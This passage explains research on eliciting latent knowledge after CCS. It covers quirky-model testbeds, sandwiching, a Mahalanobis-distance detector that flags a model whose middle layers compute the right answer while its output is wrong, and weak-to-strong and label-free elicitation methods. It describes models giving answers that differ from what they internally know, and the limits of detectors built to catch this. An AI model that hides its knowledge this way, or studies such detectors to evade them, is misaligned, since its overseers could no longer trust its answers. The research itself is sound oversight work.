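Critics and supporters of CCS both wanted better tests. Burns wrote in 2022, before the critiques, that a lack of good evaluation set-ups was holding the work back, and Farquhar and colleagues called for well-motivated testbeds a year later. The quirky models, which date from 2023, meet this need.

Mallen and colleagues explain why a testbed needs some artificial difficulty. If human experts can't answer a question, nobody can tell whether a probe has succeeded on it. Researchers can instead use questions with known answers and withhold the labels for the hard ones from the method until the final evaluation. This follows an earlier approach called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than the experts who judge the result.

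They also propose a more modest standard of usefulness. A probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human judge, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a human judge are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of yes-no questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, the answer is right 94% of the time. But if the probe has learned to simulate human judgment, it will share the judge's errors, and their agreement will be little extra evidence that the answer is right.

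### Detecting unusual internal activity

Another approach is to detect when a model's answer may be untrustworthy without trying to find the right one. Mallen and colleagues credit Christiano with proposing it in 2022, before the main critiques of CCS. The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues already contained an early form of the idea. They wanted to know whether an object on camera looks the same as yesterday for the ordinary reason, that nothing happened to it, or because someone replaced it with a careful copy. It would be enough to learn that the ordinary explanation was false, without the AI system describing how the replacement worked.

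The detector that Mallen and colleagues tested is a simple version. It compares $z$, the vector of probe outputs from every layer on a new question, with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions. The covariance matrix records how the layers vary together, and the distance from the usual pattern is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

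This distance can detect an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary. For example, if the outputs of two layers each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the distance is about 2.1 when both outputs are 2, but about 8.9 when one is 2 and the other is −2. A model that computes the right answer in its middle layers and produces a wrong one in its later layers could cause this kind of mismatch between layers.

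The method detects unusual activity, not falsehood, so a detector fitted on easy questions may also flag an honest answer to a hard one. Mallen and colleagues reported AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold for the alarm, and acknowledged that someone using the detector might find it hard to choose one.

### Weak supervision and the return to label-free methods

Burns turned to weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI. This research tests whether a model can outperform the less capable one whose imperfect labels it learns from. Mallen and colleagues loosely based their measure of the gap recovered on one from this work.

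Like CCS, this research is about getting accurate answers from a model that knows more than its supervisors. But it uses flawed labels instead of none, and changes the model's weights instead of training a probe on its activations. It has a version of the human simulator problem, because the strong model may learn to copy the weak model's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues described it in 2023 as concurrent with their own work, so it was probably not a response to the DeepMind paper. Roger's and Emmons's criticisms came early enough to have influenced it, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

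Burns also kept working on label-free methods. By 2025 he was at Anthropic and had co-authored internal coherence maximization, which uses a model's own predictions to find labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the method, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that they used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5, and that it outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. Burns had kept model outputs out of CCS, so relying on them is a larger change than a new loss function would have been.

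Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have continued to test such methods for the faults found in CCS. In March 2026, Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, described their stress tests on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog and presented label-free probes and their successors as techniques still under test.
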